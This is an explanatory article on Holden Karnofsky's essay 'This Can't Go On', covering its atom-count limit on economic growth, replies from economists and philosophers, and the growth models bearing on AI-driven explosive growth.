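# Karnofsky's "This Can't Go On" (2021): the growth argument and the evidence since

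## The 2021 essay and the calculation behind it

*This Can't Go On* is an essay about the future of economic growth that Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropy executive, published on his blog Cold Takes in August 2021. Karnofsky argued that the world economy cannot keep growing by a few percent a year for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not contain enough atoms. He told readers to be ready for growth to fade out, speed up enormously or end in a catastrophe. He thought the acceleration could come this century, most likely through artificial intelligence. His reasons for this were different from his reasons for the 10,000-year limit.

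Karnofsky had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In June 2021 he announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would share the chief executive role with Alexander Berger. Berger took global health, farm animal welfare and similar causes. Karnofsky kept the grants meant to affect the very long-run future, including grants on pandemics and risks from advanced AI. He also kept a team of researchers whose reports he drew on heavily for the blog. He left in April 2024 and later joined the technical staff of the AI company Anthropic, according to the notes for the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*.

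The essay is one of eleven posts in which Karnofsky argued that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity. His roadmap, *"Most important century" series*, places it directly after three posts that describe a strange distant future in which civilisation spreads through the galaxy and people may exist as software. *This Can't Go On* is meant to make readers less confident that the coming decades will resemble the last few. Karnofsky left the case that AI will arrive this century to later posts.

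### Growth and doubling time

Economic growth usually means the yearly rise in real GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Karnofsky's short explainer *What is Economic Growth?*, linked from the essay, compares the economy to a big farm that produces only crops. GDP is the harvest, and growth is the percentage increase in the harvest from one year to the next. The harvest can rise because each farmer produces more or because there are more farmers. Official figures count only what people pay for, so they miss free entertainment and the work family members do for each other.

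An economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, because each year's 2% applies to a larger total and 1.02^35 is almost exactly 2. Ten doublings multiply the economy by about a thousand, twenty by about a million, and 233 by about 10^70.

### Hanson's calculation

Karnofsky started from a similar calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in *Limits To Growth*, a September 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson did the calculation to answer another economist, Bryan Caplan. Hanson had written that current growth rates could not last ten thousand more years, and Caplan had replied on Econlib (2009) that people could keep getting richer in virtual reality, since economics is about value and not matter.

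Hanson assumed ten billion people and a world economy that doubles every fifteen years, or grows nearly 5% a year. In ten thousand years it would double about 667 times, which would multiply it by 10^200. Hanson compared this with the roughly 10^70 atoms in our galaxy, which make up most of the matter within a million light years of us. Each atom would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's. With ten billion (10^10) people in each economy, that means 10^140 people per atom at today's standard of living, one person per atom who is 10^140 times as rich, or some mix of the two. Hanson thought that an atom could not physically support so many people, and that creatures like us could not enjoy so high a standard of living.

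Even an economy that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of about 10^3010 over a million years. Hanson concluded from this that, within the next million years, economic growth must fall below the rate at which populations can grow. He cared about this because he expected average incomes to drop once it happened. Karnofsky used Hanson's arithmetic but did not take up his concern about incomes.

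### Karnofsky's version

Karnofsky made the assumptions milder and settled on growth of 2% a year. World output had recently grown faster than that, but part of the growth came from poorer countries adopting what richer ones already had, and he wanted a figure for frontier growth, meaning growth in the richest economies. As a check, he downloaded US data and got annualised rates of 2.5% for 2000 to 2020, 2.2% for 2010 to 2020 and 2.05% for 2015 to 2020. He pointed out that using the higher world figure would have strengthened his case.

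At 2% annual growth, the economy after 8,200 years would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086, and 8,200 times that is roughly 70.5, so the multiple is about 10^70.5.

To estimate the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky started with the highest estimate of the Milky Way's mass that he found on Wikipedia, 4.5 × 10^12 times the mass of the sun. The sun weighs about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, which puts the galaxy at about 9 × 10^42 kilograms. He divided this by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10^-27 kilograms, and got 5.4 × 10^69, which he rounded up to 10^70. Because hydrogen is the lightest element, treating the whole galaxy as hydrogen overstates the number of atoms.

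People also could not bring in more atoms from outside the galaxy within 8,200 years. Even light travels only 8,200 light-years in that time, and the mass estimates cover a region extending about 129,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre. Most of the Milky Way would be out of reach, so it is generous to assume that our descendants could use all of it.

An economy 3 × 10^70 times the size of today's, built from at most 10^70 atoms, would need, in Karnofsky's words, "multiple economies as big as today's entire world economy per atom". He wrote that one could imagine technology able to do this, but that it would demand a transformation of human life far beyond anything in history, and that he would not bet on it. He thought it much likelier that people would run out of new insights, inventions and resources first. The last step of the argument is therefore a judgement about plausibility.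 Some readers rejected it, arguing that value need not use up matter. Karnofsky replied in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, that he had never meant the argument as a mathematical proof.

The number of atoms, by contrast, hardly affects the date. At 2% growth, the economy gets ten times bigger about every 116 years, so if Karnofsky had undercounted the atoms by a factor of a million, the date would be only about 700 years later. The growth rate matters much more, as repeating the calculation at other rates shows.

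| Annual growth | Doubling time | Time to grow by a factor of 10^70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | about 16,200 years |
| 2% | 35 years | about 8,100 years |
| 4.7% (Hanson's assumption) | 15 years | about 3,500 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 610 years |
| 100% | 1 year | about 230 years |

After 10,000 years of 1% annual growth, the economy would still be well short of one present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy. Karnofsky's claim that growth must change within 10,000 years applies to growth of around 2%, and a slowdown to half that rate would already be the first of the three outcomes he describes.

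Karnofsky used the same ceiling to ask how long much faster growth could last. If output doubled every year, 250 years would multiply it by about 1.8 × 10^75, more than 10,000 times the number of atoms, so he gave 250 years as the longest such growth could last. If output doubled every month, 20 years would multiply it by about 1.8 × 10^72 (240 doublings), also past the limit. Both periods are loose upper bounds, because a civilisation could reach very few stars in either.

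Karnofsky also cited a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would rise about tenfold each century, matching the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of all hundred billion stars in the galaxy 1,100 years later. Karnofsky took this to mean that growth might reach its limits sooner than his own count of atoms suggested, though an economy can also grow by getting more value from each unit of energy.

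### Two charts and three futures

Karnofsky built the essay around two charts of the size of the world economy. The first begins in about 1950 and has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal percentage increases and steady growth appears as a straight line. The line is nearly straight, and a single dotted line extends it into the future. Karnofsky called this outlook "Business As Usual", in which each year differs a little from the one before and most people can take a few years to adapt. The second chart uses the same data but begins in about 5000 BC, so the first chart is a close-up of its right-hand edge. The line in the second chart is jagged and almost flat for most of its length, then bends upward until it is close to vertical at that edge, where several dotted lines fan out.

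Karnofsky argued that growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of centuries old, and that people who have known nothing else will easily mistake it for normal. He believed a chart of science and technology would look much the same. Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. This is weak evidence because books of this kind may favour the recent past, as Karnofsky half conceded in a footnote.

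The dotted lines on the second chart show three possible futures. In the one Karnofsky called stagnation, growth slows and eventually all but stops, and people are left to argue over how to divide a fixed total. In an explosion, growth accelerates further until the economy doubles every year, or even every week or hour, and then runs into the limits. In a collapse, there is a global catastrophe and growth never returns to today's rate; human extinction is the extreme case. Karnofsky admitted that nothing in the charts points to a collapse. He included it because of dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, which Toby Ord discusses in *The Precipice*. He also allowed that something else might happen.

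Stagnation and explosion end more similarly than they sound, because an exploding economy reaches the same limit sooner and then also has to slow down. They differ in how rich the world becomes, how fast that happens, and how much time people have to adjust.

### What he concluded about this century

Karnofsky wrote that we live in one of the two fastest-growing centuries so far, the 20th and the 21st. He inferred from the atom count that this will probably remain one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. If growth at today's rate can last at most another 8,200 years, there is room for only about 82 more centuries like this one. He noted that there could be more if centuries of decline came in between and made room for fresh growth. A place in the top 80 is remarkable if civilisation lasts for millions of years, but it is also compatible with 2% growth in 2100, 2500 and 5000.

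Karnofsky had two other grounds for the stronger possibility, that this could be the fastest-growing century of all "by a lot". The first was the bend in the second chart. He did not think stagnation the most likely future, because the long-run record shows growth speeding up, and a curve that his colleague David Roodman had fitted to that record reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky read this as a sign that growth might go as fast as it can before meeting its limits, though he acknowledged in *A note on historical economic growth* that researchers dispute whether the historical data fit such a curve. The second was that a technology able to copy human minds, or do the same work as they do, might drive such growth. Advanced AI was his main candidate. In the roadmap, he put the odds of AI powerful enough to bring about a change on this scale at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and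 about two in three by 2100. He based these odds mainly on estimates of the computing power such a system would need, and the argument about atoms plays no part in them.

*The future of growth* (2017), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had already drawn a quite different lesson from the same calculation. It used Hanson's figures to show that, after only 3,000 years at his growth rate, every atom in the galaxy would have to produce one person's share of today's economy. It agreed that growth must therefore fall close to zero fairly soon on a cosmic timescale. But world growth had been declining since the 1960s, so its peak might already have passed. On this view, it would be overconfident to put more than 90% on ever seeing faster growth again. The atom count is consistent with both this future and Karnofsky's, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

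Karnofsky closes by comparing the world to passengers in a plane racing down a runway, who chat about their seatbelts and the background roar while the tarmac runs out. The image fits what he expected from AI, but it makes it easy to forget that the atom count alone puts the limit on growth about 8,000 years away.

Many readers noticed the gap. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* Karnofsky summed up their reaction as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" and explained why he thought on such a scale. His main reason was moral. He wanted to do as much good as possible, counted all persons equally, and expected far more of them to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations. If anything people do now could affect all those lives, then it matters whether today's events push the world towards explosion, stagnation or collapse. He thought lowering the risk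 of an existential catastrophe was an obvious example of something that could. This argument gives people a reason to care about the distant future if they can affect it, but it does not bring the deadline any closer.

His other reason was that people tend to dismiss wild claims about the future because they assume that the way things have been for generations is stable. He tried to look at the present as an observer billions of years old might, for whom cars, cranes and aeroplanes appeared a moment ago and the rapid growth of the past two hundred years has barely begun. Karnofsky hoped that readers who took this view would be quicker to notice when a strange possibility was about to come true.

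## Replies to the claim that 2% growth must end within 10,000 years

Several readers doubted that counting the atoms in the galaxy could show when growth has to stop, because GDP counts things at the price people pay for them. A haircut, a song and a tonne of gravel can each add a hundred dollars to GDP, and no rule fixes how many atoms it takes to produce a hundred dollars of GDP.

### Value without matter

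Bryan Caplan objected to Robin Hanson's version of the argument on Econlib in 2009. He predicted working virtual reality within a century and asked why growth of 1%, or even 10%, could not then continue forever inside simulations. If computing power ran short, he thought people would happily accept simulations that were not accurate down to the microscopic level. A commenter, Rolf Andreassen, answered that simulations still need matter and energy, and that thermodynamics limits how efficiently they can run. Even if a civilisation expands at the speed of light, the mass it can reach grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth would eventually overtake it.

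In a second post on Econlib, Caplan made the example more extreme by imagining a universe containing one person and one very good virtual-reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours, if they find virtual reality a good substitute for the real thing.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that someone who valued being a god infinitely would stake half their income on any chance of it, however small, and he doubted that anyone would. He had already used dice to make the same point about a standard of living 10^140 times subsistence. If a person's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of their income, four times the income is twice as good. Someone at subsistence would then turn down a guaranteed twentyfold rise, to today's world average, for the chance to roll 69 ten-sided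 dice and get the 10^140-fold rise only if every die came up 1. Hanson thought no experience available to creatures like us could be that good.

The philosopher Toby Ord had a different objection, which a reader, William Kiely, quoted in the comments on Karnofsky's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Physicists conjecture that a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If each has a finite value, there must be a maximum, but Ord pointed out that we still wouldn't know how high it is or how quickly it rises as the region gets larger. He added that the conjecture might be false and that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value. Kiely suggested that a digital mind with a million times the computing power of another might have far more than a million times the welfare, in which case value per atom would not be fixed.

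Another commenter in the same thread wanted to count information instead of atoms, because a radio broadcast of an opera can be valuable without using up matter. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold, but the commenter believed this limit was too large to matter over 10,000 years. Kiely calculated that the bound for the Earth is about 10^75 bits, and that 2% growth would multiply the economy by that much in about 8,700 years. For the galaxy, the two settled on 4 × 10^106 bits, a factor that 2% growth would reach in about 12,400 years. So counting bits makes little difference to the date, provided that value rises no faster than the number of bits. Ord's objection applies here too, since *n* bits can be in 2^*n* different states, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that the bound limits the number of states but not their value.

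### The gamble and the perfect year

On 27 August 2021 Karnofsky answered readers who thought creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. He agreed that this was conceivable. For example, someone might discover an experience that the market values at 10^85 of today's dollars. World output is a little under 10^14 dollars a year, so one person having this experience would add about 10^71 of today's world economies to GDP, or ten for every atom in the galaxy. The value would come from the 10^28 or so atoms in that person's body.

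He described a gamble to show how good the experience would have to be. A person who was neutral about risk, and valued their own life at no more than a year of world output, would gladly accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took the gamble, there would be roughly a 90% chance that all of them would die.

Karnofsky's other illustration was the "perfect year", in which every second is as good as the best second of your life. Karnofsky assumed each of those seconds was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. If one person for every atom in the galaxy had such a year, the total value by Karnofsky's figures would be 3 × 10^78 times today's economy, which 2% growth would reach in 9,150 years. For that growth to continue another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become 20 billion times better than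 the perfect one. Karnofsky mistakenly used 3 × 10^8 seconds in a year instead of about 3 × 10^7, but correcting this makes the date only about 116 years earlier.

In *This Can Go On*, two Progress Forum posts dated 30 July and 5 August 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to the gamble. GDP per person in the United States is more than twice that in Greece, yet few Greeks would play Russian roulette with half the chambers loaded to move to the United States. Americans today are about 50 times richer than people in the Roman Empire, but Patel didn't think they would accept a 50 in 51 chance of death to avoid being sent back there. He thought Karnofsky was wrong to treat happiness as proportional to the value of what people consume, and wrong to treat willingness to risk death as proportional to happiness, when dying is also bad in itself.

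The first point seriously weakens Hanson's argument. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, each doubling of income adds the same amount. Hanson's person at subsistence would then want odds of about 1 in 108 before giving up the guaranteed rise, far better than the odds of 69 dice all coming up 1. If population stayed constant, 10,000 years of 2% growth would double incomes about 286 times. The resulting gain in satisfaction would be about 50 times the gain from Rome to modern America, which is enormous but not absurd.

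Karnofsky could reply that he meant a different kind of growth. He said that 2% growth meant "2% really real growth", or 2% more each year of whatever makes the world's output valuable. If GDP can multiply by 10^70 while lives become only moderately better, GDP might keep growing for longer, but its growth would matter much less.

Patel also distrusted intuitions about what an atom can do. In theory a hydrogen atom can store about 4 million bits, far more than most people would guess, and an ancient Egyptian would have found today's output per person just as hard to believe. These examples are a good reason to be humble about the limit, but they don't show that it is much further away. Even if each of those bits could support a whole world economy, the factor of 4 million would allow less than 800 more years of 2% growth.

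In the same follow-up, Karnofsky made a better argument that doesn't depend on the gamble. He argued that to create so much value, people would probably need to understand what they value and how to arrange matter to produce it. Once they did, he expected them to rearrange the galaxy quickly and come close to the limit, and he saw no reason why they would instead improve things by 2% a year for thousands of years. He granted that steady growth was possible in theory, but asked why anyone should expect it when the trend is only a couple of centuries old. He later called his reasoning about atoms "hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Misc thematic links* and recommended a more technical paper, which he had only skimmed.

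### A slow simmer

In the first of his two posts, Patel accepted that 2% growth could not last 8,200 years. He added a fourth possible future, which he called a "simmer", to stagnation, explosion and collapse. In a simmer, growth slows to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years. He chose that period because the nearest other galaxy is about 25,000 light-years away. After that, civilisation could spread from galaxy to galaxy, and the economy would grow roughly in proportion to the cube of time.

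The sustainable annual growth rate over 25,000 years is the natural logarithm of the total growth factor, divided by 25,000. If one atom can support one present-day world economy, the galaxy's 10^70 atoms allow growth by a factor of 10^70, and ln(10^70)/25,000 is about 0.65% a year. Patel gave just over 0.5%. His numbers fit a count of about 10^57 atoms, Hanson's figure for the solar system, so he understated his own case.

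| Atoms needed to support one present-day world economy | Rate with 10^70 atoms | Patel's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65% | 0.5% |
| 10^28 (one human body) | 0.39% | 0.26% |
| 10^38 (all human bodies) | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| 10^50 (the Earth, as now) | 0.18% | 0.06% |

The last row assumes no improvement in what people can do with an atom, so growth comes only from making the rest of the galaxy as productive as the Earth is today. The rates are so similar because they depend on the logarithm of the limit, which changes only modestly even when the limit changes hugely. The simmer therefore remains possible under most estimates of how much value an atom can hold.

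The calculation is more sensitive to distance than to the number of atoms. Nobody could reach the whole Milky Way in 25,000 years, but having a tenth as many atoms would lower the growth rate by only 0.01 percentage points. The bigger problem is that the closest galaxies are small. The next large one, Andromeda, is more than 2 million light-years away, and growth by a factor of 10^70 over 2 million years averages less than 0.01% a year.

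The simmer matters to Karnofsky's argument because it is undramatic. At 0.2% a year, the economy would still double about every 350 years. Patel guessed that an invention as important as the computer might come along every 500 years, or about 50 times before people left the galaxy. He thought that with so much still changing, any one century was unlikely to fix the course of civilisation. A slowdown from 2% to 0.5%, spread over centuries, might pass without anyone noticing a turning point. The simmer could still be called a very slow version of stagnation, and Karnofsky himself had mentioned growth falling gradually and never returning to today's rate. The atom count shows that today's rate has to end, but not whether it will end abruptly.

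Patel accepted that AI powerful enough to take control of civilisation could also raise growth rates, which would rule out a simmer, and he did not claim that a simmer was more likely than an explosion. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky told Patel that the central claim of the series was that transformative AI could arrive this century. He included the material on how strange our era is, such as the atom count, to answer people who found that claim too wild to consider.

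### A physical limit to value

Several months before Karnofsky's essay, Sandberg and Manheim tried to replace the intuition about atoms with physics in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021). They started with the roughly 100,000 years it would take to settle the Milky Way. Growth of 2% a year over that time would multiply world output by 10^860. They then calculated how much growth the galaxy could support under increasingly generous assumptions. Turning its whole mass into plutonium, valued at today's price, would allow growth of 0.075% a year. Turning it into human beings would allow 0.08% if each produced a million dollars a year, and 0.1% if each produced as much as the entire world does now.

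In their most extravagant case, each person produces a googol (10^100) dollars a year, which is 10^86 times current world output. Even that gives growth of only 0.3% a year, or about 0.5% if people settle the galaxy in 60,000 years. In the longer run, the speed of light limits how fast people can reach new matter, so the amount within reach grows at most with the cube of time. They concluded that economic growth must therefore eventually become polynomial.

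These rates are low largely because the period is so long. If a galaxy full of people each produced a googol dollars a year, their economy would be about 4 × 10^126 times the size of today's, and 2% growth would take some 14,700 years to reach that size. The paper makes a strong case against 2% growth lasting 100,000 years. Lowering the limit to 10,000 years requires a tighter assumption about how much one person can produce, which is again a judgement about plausibility.

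Sandberg and Manheim also answered Ord's suggestion of infinite value by arguing that value of any kind must be finite. For value to affect a decision, some physical being has to compare outcomes, and a finite region allows only finitely many outcomes to compare. A finite number can capture even the preference of people who say that one good is infinitely better than another, for example that no number of bananas could make up for losing their life. If the universe can hold at most *M* bananas, a life worth *M* + 1 bananas outweighs all of them.

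This proves that there is a limit, but the limit could be extremely distant. Sandberg and Manheim estimated that the space within reach over 100,000 years could store 10^134 bits, enough to write down a number with about 3 × 10^133 digits. If value could be as large as that number, 2% growth would not reach the limit for more than 10^135 years. They did not think value could consist of storing large numbers, but that is a view about value that does not follow from physics alone. They also accepted that future physics might overturn their limits, though they noted that discoveries have more often tightened such limits than removed them. They did not suggest that exponential growth was about to end.

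### Energy

Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, derived a much earlier date from energy use, which has grown by 2 to 3% a year for about a century. At 2.3%, the rate in the calculation that Karnofsky cited, energy use would rise from today's 18 terawatts to more than all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years, and to more than the combined output of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500. Growth in energy use would have to end before the second date, because nobody could collect the starlight in time. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *The future of growth: Near-zero growth rates*, put the limit more than 500 years earlier.

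New energy sources would not help much on Earth, since almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Murphy calculated that, at the same growth rate, waste heat would make the planet's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. He used this to show how absurd the extrapolation is, and expected growth in energy use to stop well before then.

An economy can keep growing after its energy use levels off if it gets more value from each unit of energy. World output has grown by about 3% a year, with roughly 2 points coming from using more energy and 1 from using less energy per dollar. Murphy didn't think such growth could last long. Electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Once efficiency stops improving, all further growth would have to come from activities that use almost no resources. If physical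 goods made up half the economy when energy use levelled off, they would make up 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would be almost free, and one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concluded that prices would settle above zero, and that economic growth would probably stop within a century of physical growth stopping.

The economics writer Noah Smith answered Murphy's earlier version of this argument in 2012, in a post he later republished on Noahpinion. He accepted the arithmetic for energy but thought Murphy was wrong about prices. Smith pointed out that air is also limited and essential, yet it is free and nobody corners the market in it. He also thought output could grow in virtual worlds that need little energy. Even if a hundred people refused to move into them, the economy would still grow as long as everyone else kept getting richer.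 He noted that Murphy had agreed that life could keep improving with a fixed supply of energy, an improvement that economists would count as growth.

The comparison with air is imperfect because there is more air than anyone wants. Energy would become as cheap only if people stopped finding new uses for it, such as running ever larger virtual worlds. Murphy's prediction also has a gap, since an essential good can take up a shrinking share of spending without becoming free, as food has done in rich countries. His argument makes it very unlikely that energy use can grow at 2.3% a year for another thousand years. How long the rest of the economy could keep growing after energy use levels off depends on how much value people can get from a fixed supply of energy.

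Smith also expected growth to end, but for a different reason. Economists usually assume people always want more of something, and he doubted this would hold forever. He thought people might eventually learn to change their own desires and be content with the world as it is, which would be far easier than endlessly inventing new things to want.

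## Why the change might come this century: growth models and economists' objections

Karnofsky's case for explosive growth this century rests on a feedback loop. For most of history, richer societies could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report by his colleague Tom Davidson that Karnofsky had prompted, dates the end of this loop to about 1880. Families in the richest countries were having fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more people. Since about 1900, income per person in those countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. AI that could do research and most other work might restore the loop, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

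### Growth that speeds up

Ideas matter so much to the loop because everyone can use the same idea at once. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. If investment doubles the first three over a generation, output doubles too, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. If technology also doubles, output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled again.

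A simple equation describes growth of this kind:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the rate rises as the economy gets larger, and growth is hyperbolic. Output then becomes infinite after 1/(b × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. With growth of 2% and b = 1, that takes 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years. The economy doubles in the first 25 years and is then growing at 4%. The next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that takes 6.25, and the whole infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 years.

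No real economy can become infinite. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point, for instance because new ideas take time to spread. In one of his simulations, growth used up natural resources and the explosion turned into a crash.

### Roodman's projection

Roodman fitted a version of this equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Over that period, annual output rises from $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion. To allow for shocks such as plagues and wars, he added randomness to the equation and ran it 10,000 times. The real record stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

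Growth over the past half-century has been slower and steadier than the equation predicts, and all four data points since 1990 were lower than predicted. According to Davidson, the model's median prediction for 2019 was 7.1% growth, when the world economy was growing at about 3%. Davidson calculated that the growth rate has historically risen by about 40% each time output doubled, which corresponds to a b of a little under 0.5. With that value, the formula gives infinite output in about 29 years if growth starts at 7.1%, close to Roodman's date, but in about 69 years if it starts at 3%.

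Davidson built a rival model that starts from the actual growth rate and gives recent data more weight. Its median date for growth reaching 30% a year was 2093, compared with 2044 in Roodman's model, and it gave a 15% chance that this would never happen. He thought Roodman's dates were too early and his own model was too conservative. Both models assume that the old feedback loop still works, even though richer societies no longer have more children.

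An earlier forecast of this type has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

### One curve or several

The early figures are also very uncertain. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of ancient output are mainly estimates of population. Roodman quotes a widely used source of population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

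In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones thought the only certainty about the distant past was that income per person must have grown at close to 0% for most of history, because faster growth would imply that our ancestors were too poor to survive. This fits both a smooth acceleration and thousands of years of almost no growth followed by a single jump in the 19th century. Roodman's own test suggests a break, because when he fitted his model only to the data before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range or above it.

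Population figures also look more like a series of phases. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population at first grew exponentially, at about 0.05% a year. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700. If the hyperbolic phase continued, population would become infinite in 2030, but Yakovenko concluded that the phase is already over.

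If growth has moved through separate phases, we can't predict when the next change will come by fitting a curve to the whole record, though another change could still come. Davidson noted that growth had already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and then to 3%, and did not want to rule out another tenfold rise. Jones objected that the ratio depends on ancient growth rates nobody knows. There is good evidence that growth rose by about 3 percentage points, but it has never risen by anything like 30. Davidson partly agreed, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. His reply is a good answer to the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect such growth. The case for expecting it has to rest on what AI could do to the feedback loop.

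### The case for a stall

The same loop can also support an argument that growth will fade. In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky recommended a paper by the economist Charles Jones on semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, people produce ideas, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Keeping income per person growing at the same rate therefore takes more and more researchers, which in the long run requires a growing population.

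Charles Jones estimated that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US living standards in recent decades. Most of the rest came from better education, better use of people's talents and a larger share of people doing research. None of these can rise forever. Once they stop rising, growth in living standards falls to 0.3% a year, a rate at which incomes double in about 230 years. If the population also shrinks, living standards level off.

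The world has a lot of unused talent, and drawing on it would postpone the slowdown but not prevent it. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people worked full time in research, and in 2016 women made up less than 12% of US inventors. By one estimate in the paper, removing the barriers behind this gap could raise annual US growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century.

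AI could prevent this stall by doing the research itself. In one of the models Charles Jones discusses, growth becomes explosive if the automated share of research tasks rises far enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The theory therefore predicts that growth will stall if research continues to depend on people, but might explode if it doesn't. Davidson found both futures plausible.

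### If AI can replace workers

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They defined explosive growth by the usual threshold of about 30% a year.

Their first argument is that the restored loop should be strong enough to make growth hyperbolic. If AI can do all human work, society can expand its workforce by investing in more machines. Suppose that a 1% increase in machines, including AI workers, raises output by β%. Existing estimates suggest that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves technology by about 0.32%. Growth is then hyperbolic if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which only requires β to be above 0.68. A second copy of every factory and worker should roughly double output, which would make β about 1.

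The second argument does not depend on technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, investing about 20% of output would expand the digital workforce fast enough for growth of 30% a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they could fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

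Their third argument allows for work that AI can't do. If 10% of tasks still need people, workers can move from automated jobs to those tasks. Under a plausible assumption about how far one task can substitute for another, output would rise a hundredfold. That would mean growth of more than 30% a year if the rise took less than 18 years, but less than 10% a year if it took 50. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly businesses put AI to use, as well as on when AI can do the work.

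In a later model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth exceeded 20% with only 30% of useful tasks automated, though exceeding 30% growth required automating roughly 50 to 70% of them.

Of the objections, Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to use AI. They pointed to England's bans on skilled workers and machines leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution, which smugglers got around and Parliament had repealed by the 1840s. They were less sure about bottlenecks in inputs such as land and energy, which might be hard to expand quickly. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against much confidence in this figure because it comes from applying economic models to conditions in which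 nobody has tested them. Karnofsky's own organisation, Open Philanthropy, produced or funded much of this work. It employed Roodman and Davidson and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review.

### The reviews of Davidson's report

Davidson thanked Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Charles Jones for comments, and Anton Korinek and several others for reviewing drafts in depth. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek called the report inspiring but said that any answers to its questions were bound to be speculative. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that Open Philanthropy recruited Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, as a reviewer. He thought 30% growth very unlikely.

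Benjamin Jones's main reason was bottlenecks. People spend a growing share of their money on things that are still hard to produce, and these increasingly determine how fast the economy can grow. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a couple of percent, because food became cheap as farms became productive. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year without speeding up the economy as a whole.

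Automation alone may not remove such bottlenecks. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may make traffic worse. Faster travel would require a new way of travelling, and inventing one might take slow experiments. Building it would make aircraft, airports and pilots' skills obsolete, and their owners would probably resist. Jones pointed out that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about 1,000 times richer (actually about 700), whereas Americans today have about 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation.

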